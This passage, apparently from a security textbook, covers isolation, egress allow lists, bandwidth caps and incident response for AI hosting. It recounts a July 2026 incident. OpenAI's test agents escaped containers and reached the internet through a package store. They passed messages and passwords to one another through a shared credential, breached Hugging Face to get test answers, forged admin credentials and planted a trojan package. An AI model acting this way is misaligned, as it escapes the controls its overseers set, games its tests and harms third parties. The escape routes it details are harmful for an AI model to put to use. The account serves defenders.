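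Customers with small models may also share a GPU. The cheapest arrangement is *time slicing*, in which their programs take turns on the whole chip and the hardware doesn't reserve memory for each. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide some data-center chips into as many as seven parts with separate memory and computing units. This isolates customers better but wastes capacity when a model needs slightly more than one part. Containers on different parts of a chip still share the machine's driver, so a provider that wants strong isolation also needs a virtual machine for each customer.

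### Three hosting services in 2024

AI hosting services run models that customers upload, so an attacker can get code into a container by signing up as a customer. In 2024 Wiz tested what such a customer could reach at Hugging Face by uploading a model that ran Wiz's commands when it loaded. Hugging Face scanned uploads for dangerous files but still ran the ones it flagged, because many users depended on the pickle format.

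The researchers' container could reach the metadata service and take on the machine's identity. They could then read secrets in the cluster, which could have given them access to other customers' models. Wiz recommended blocking containers from the metadata service. The flat design in the example has the same fault, since code that needed access to one model had an identity with access to much more.

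Wiz also tested Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' applications. The container that ran the finished application was "quite restrictive and isolated", so the researchers turned to the earlier step that builds the application. From there they could reach a registry shared by many customers and could have overwritten other customers' software. A provider therefore has to isolate every environment where a customer's code runs, including short-lived build environments.

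At Replicate, another hosting service, the weak point was a request queue. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the queue probably served multiple customers, so anyone who could change its contents might influence other customers' results. The researchers didn't have the queue's password, but their container shared part of its network with a connection that was already logged in. Replicate has fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News (2024) reports no evidence that anyone exploited it against customers.

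SAP's AI service also ran customers' code in a shared environment. A network proxy prevented the researchers' container from scanning the internal network, but only at first. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports vulnerabilities that exposed customers' cloud environments and private AI files.

Hugging Face worked with Wiz and strengthened its platform, so these findings describe the services as they were at the time. The findings also come from Wiz, which publicizes its successes. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) groups the three services together with flaws in NVIDIA's software, but a list of successful attacks does not show how many other services would have resisted.

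### Allow-listed egress

An intruder who reaches valuable data still has to send it somewhere. A serving container in the example needs to connect only to the gateway, its log store and the key service. With an *allow list*, the firewall permits those three connections and blocks all others, including any to the public internet.

The list of permitted services should account for what each one can do. Many companies keep a package store, which downloads software from the internet and passes it to internal machines. If an intruder on one of those machines can make the store fetch any address, the machine has internet access even though its own firewall rules forbid it. OpenAI calls this "transitive" access, and its agents escaped this way in July.

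Allowing connections to a popular website is also risky, because the attacker can have an account there. The agents controlled the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Their program on each machine fetched commands from the dataset and uploaded the results there. A machine that processes datasets has ordinary reasons to connect to that site, so a list of permitted addresses would not have distinguished this traffic from normal work.

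An allow list can restrict the type of request as well as the destination. OpenAI gave some research agents a service for reading web pages, and in May 2026 agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials. Allowing only read requests through the service would have blocked this, but some useful websites also need other kinds of requests.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

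Since model weights are large, a provider can also slow their theft with a bandwidth cap. If a model has size $S$ and the intruder can use $k$ routes, each limited to $r$ bytes per second, the theft takes

$$T = \frac{S}{k\,r}$$

Sending a terabyte over one route takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size and using more routes.

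| What the thief sends | At 10 MB/s per route | At 100 KB/s per route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB over one route | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Compressed to 250 GB, one route | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1 TB over ten routes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Compressed, ten routes | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

A text service can work within the lower cap. At roughly 4 bytes per token, a machine that generates 25,000 tokens per second across all its customers sends 100 kilobytes per second. Formatting adds to this, and a machine that returns images or video needs a much higher cap.

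A provider with 1,000 machines that each need to send 100 kilobytes per second must allow 100 megabytes per second in total, and at that rate a terabyte of weights can leave in less than three hours. A cap on total outbound traffic therefore gives a large provider little protection. The provider has to limit each machine, which works only if segmentation keeps an intruder from taking over many of them. The gateway can also limit how much data each customer receives, in case the intruder hides pieces of the weights in replies to an accomplice.

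How low a cap must be depends on how quickly someone notices the intruder. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the breach came on 19 July. In those 11 days, an intruder could have taken 9.5 terabytes at 10 megabytes per second. At 100 kilobytes per second, they could have taken 95 gigabytes, which is under 10% of the terabyte model but 38% of the compressed version.

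Bandwidth caps do little to protect smaller secrets. The agents wanted answers to their tests, not weights, and the files they took included one of 731 megabytes and another of 16. At 100 kilobytes per second, the larger file takes about two hours to transfer, the smaller one less than three minutes, and a password a fraction of a second.

### How the agents left OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to run ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted.

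Many of the containers used the same Artifactory credential by design. Agents in separate tests used it to leave one another messages, and over time they shared techniques and stolen passwords. Separating the containers did not prevent this, because every container could write to the same store.

On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got around them by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, the package store, which could make outside connections. OpenAI's report describes no escape from the virtual machine in this sequence, so a stronger virtual machine would not have stopped the agent from reaching the internet. Removing Artifactory's own internet access might have stopped it, but someone would then have had to approve and copy in every package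 the agents needed.

From there, the agents used another company's test environment as a base. A customer of Modal, a cloud service, had put an application for running hacking exercises online without requiring a login. The agents gained full control inside the customer's container and launched the attack on Hugging Face from it. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that its platform "was not compromised in any way", and OpenAI accepts this in its report. If so, Modal's barrier between customers held, and the agents got in because the customer's application required no login. Both companies rely on Modal's own finding, and neither mentions an independent test.

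### What happened inside Hugging Face

The agents entered Hugging Face through the system that processes uploaded datasets and ran code on 41 of its workers. They gained full control of at least one machine and collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's private network (VPN). They used the VPN credentials to connect an outside machine to that network and bypass protections that relied on requests coming from inside it. The repositories relied partly on a request's location, a weakness that zero trust is supposed to prevent.

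The agents downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was a set of solutions to hacking tests in five datasets, according to Hugging Face's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean.

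Hugging Face attributes the breach to familiar weaknesses, including exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Wiz had found the first two in other parts of the platform in 2024. The agents differed from a human attacker mainly in their persistence. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, most of which achieved nothing. An overlooked permission is more dangerous when an attacker can try thousands of paths over a weekend.

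Agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, some of them used a recently published kernel flaw to break out of a container, then became administrators of a cluster. They created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The last column of the earlier table is valid only if this is impossible, because it is based on firewalls that a cluster administrator cannot change.

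### What developers say they have deployed

TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* relays an earlier press report that OpenAI kept proprietary technology on offline systems and blocked external connections unless someone approved them. OpenAI did not answer TechRadar's questions. Even if the report was accurate, the policy did not stop agents that could exploit an approved service.

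Since the incident, OpenAI says it requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the cluster. This code is not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through other systems, although some of it can use a store of saved web pages. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for unusual volumes of data.

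These measures address the July failures, but OpenAI says some are still under way and has published no test results. They also apply to its research systems, and the report gives few details about the machines that serve customers. Anthropic called its own outbound limits preliminary in 2025. Neither company has said how much data it lets a serving machine send, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

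### Containing an intruder

Someone first has to decide that an alert justifies stopping work. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network scanning, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

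OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behavior. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A thief would then have about an hour, enough to take 36 gigabytes at 10 megabytes per second. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

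The next step is to cut the intruder's connections. NSA and its partners advise operators to prepare a way to cut all inbound connections to a model in a major incident. That would not have been enough at Hugging Face, because the agents' program fetched its commands over outbound connections. The operator should block traffic in both directions, though this also interrupts service for legitimate customers. If the network is segmented, the operator may be able to disconnect one zone and keep the others running.

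Before anyone erases a compromised machine, responders should copy its disk and, if possible, its memory. The logs should already be in storage that the intruder cannot alter, as the 2024 guidance recommends. Saved evidence also helped connect OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents used, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

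Hugging Face used language models to analyze its logs and finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

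Responders must also revoke every credential the intruder could have read. An intruder who has the *signing key*, the secret a system uses to issue credentials, can forge new ones even after responders delete the intruder's accounts. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators again. The system will keep accepting forged credentials until the operator replaces the signing key, which also invalidates every legitimate credential made with it.

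Finally, the operator rebuilds the affected machines. NSA and its partners recommend keeping an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof place, with its hash in a separate vault. The rebuild should use those copies, not the registry's. In July, an agent at OpenAI stored its own software in Artifactory under the name of a trusted package. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program had run it, but rebuilding a machine with that package would have let the intruder back in.

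A rebuilt server also keeps the original weakness unless someone fixes it. OpenAI took its compromised Artifactory server offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt one running within hours, without the shared credential and with the known flaws blocked. Agents reached the internet again in less than two days because the new server was still connected to both the test environment and the internet. After the second compromise was discovered, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment.
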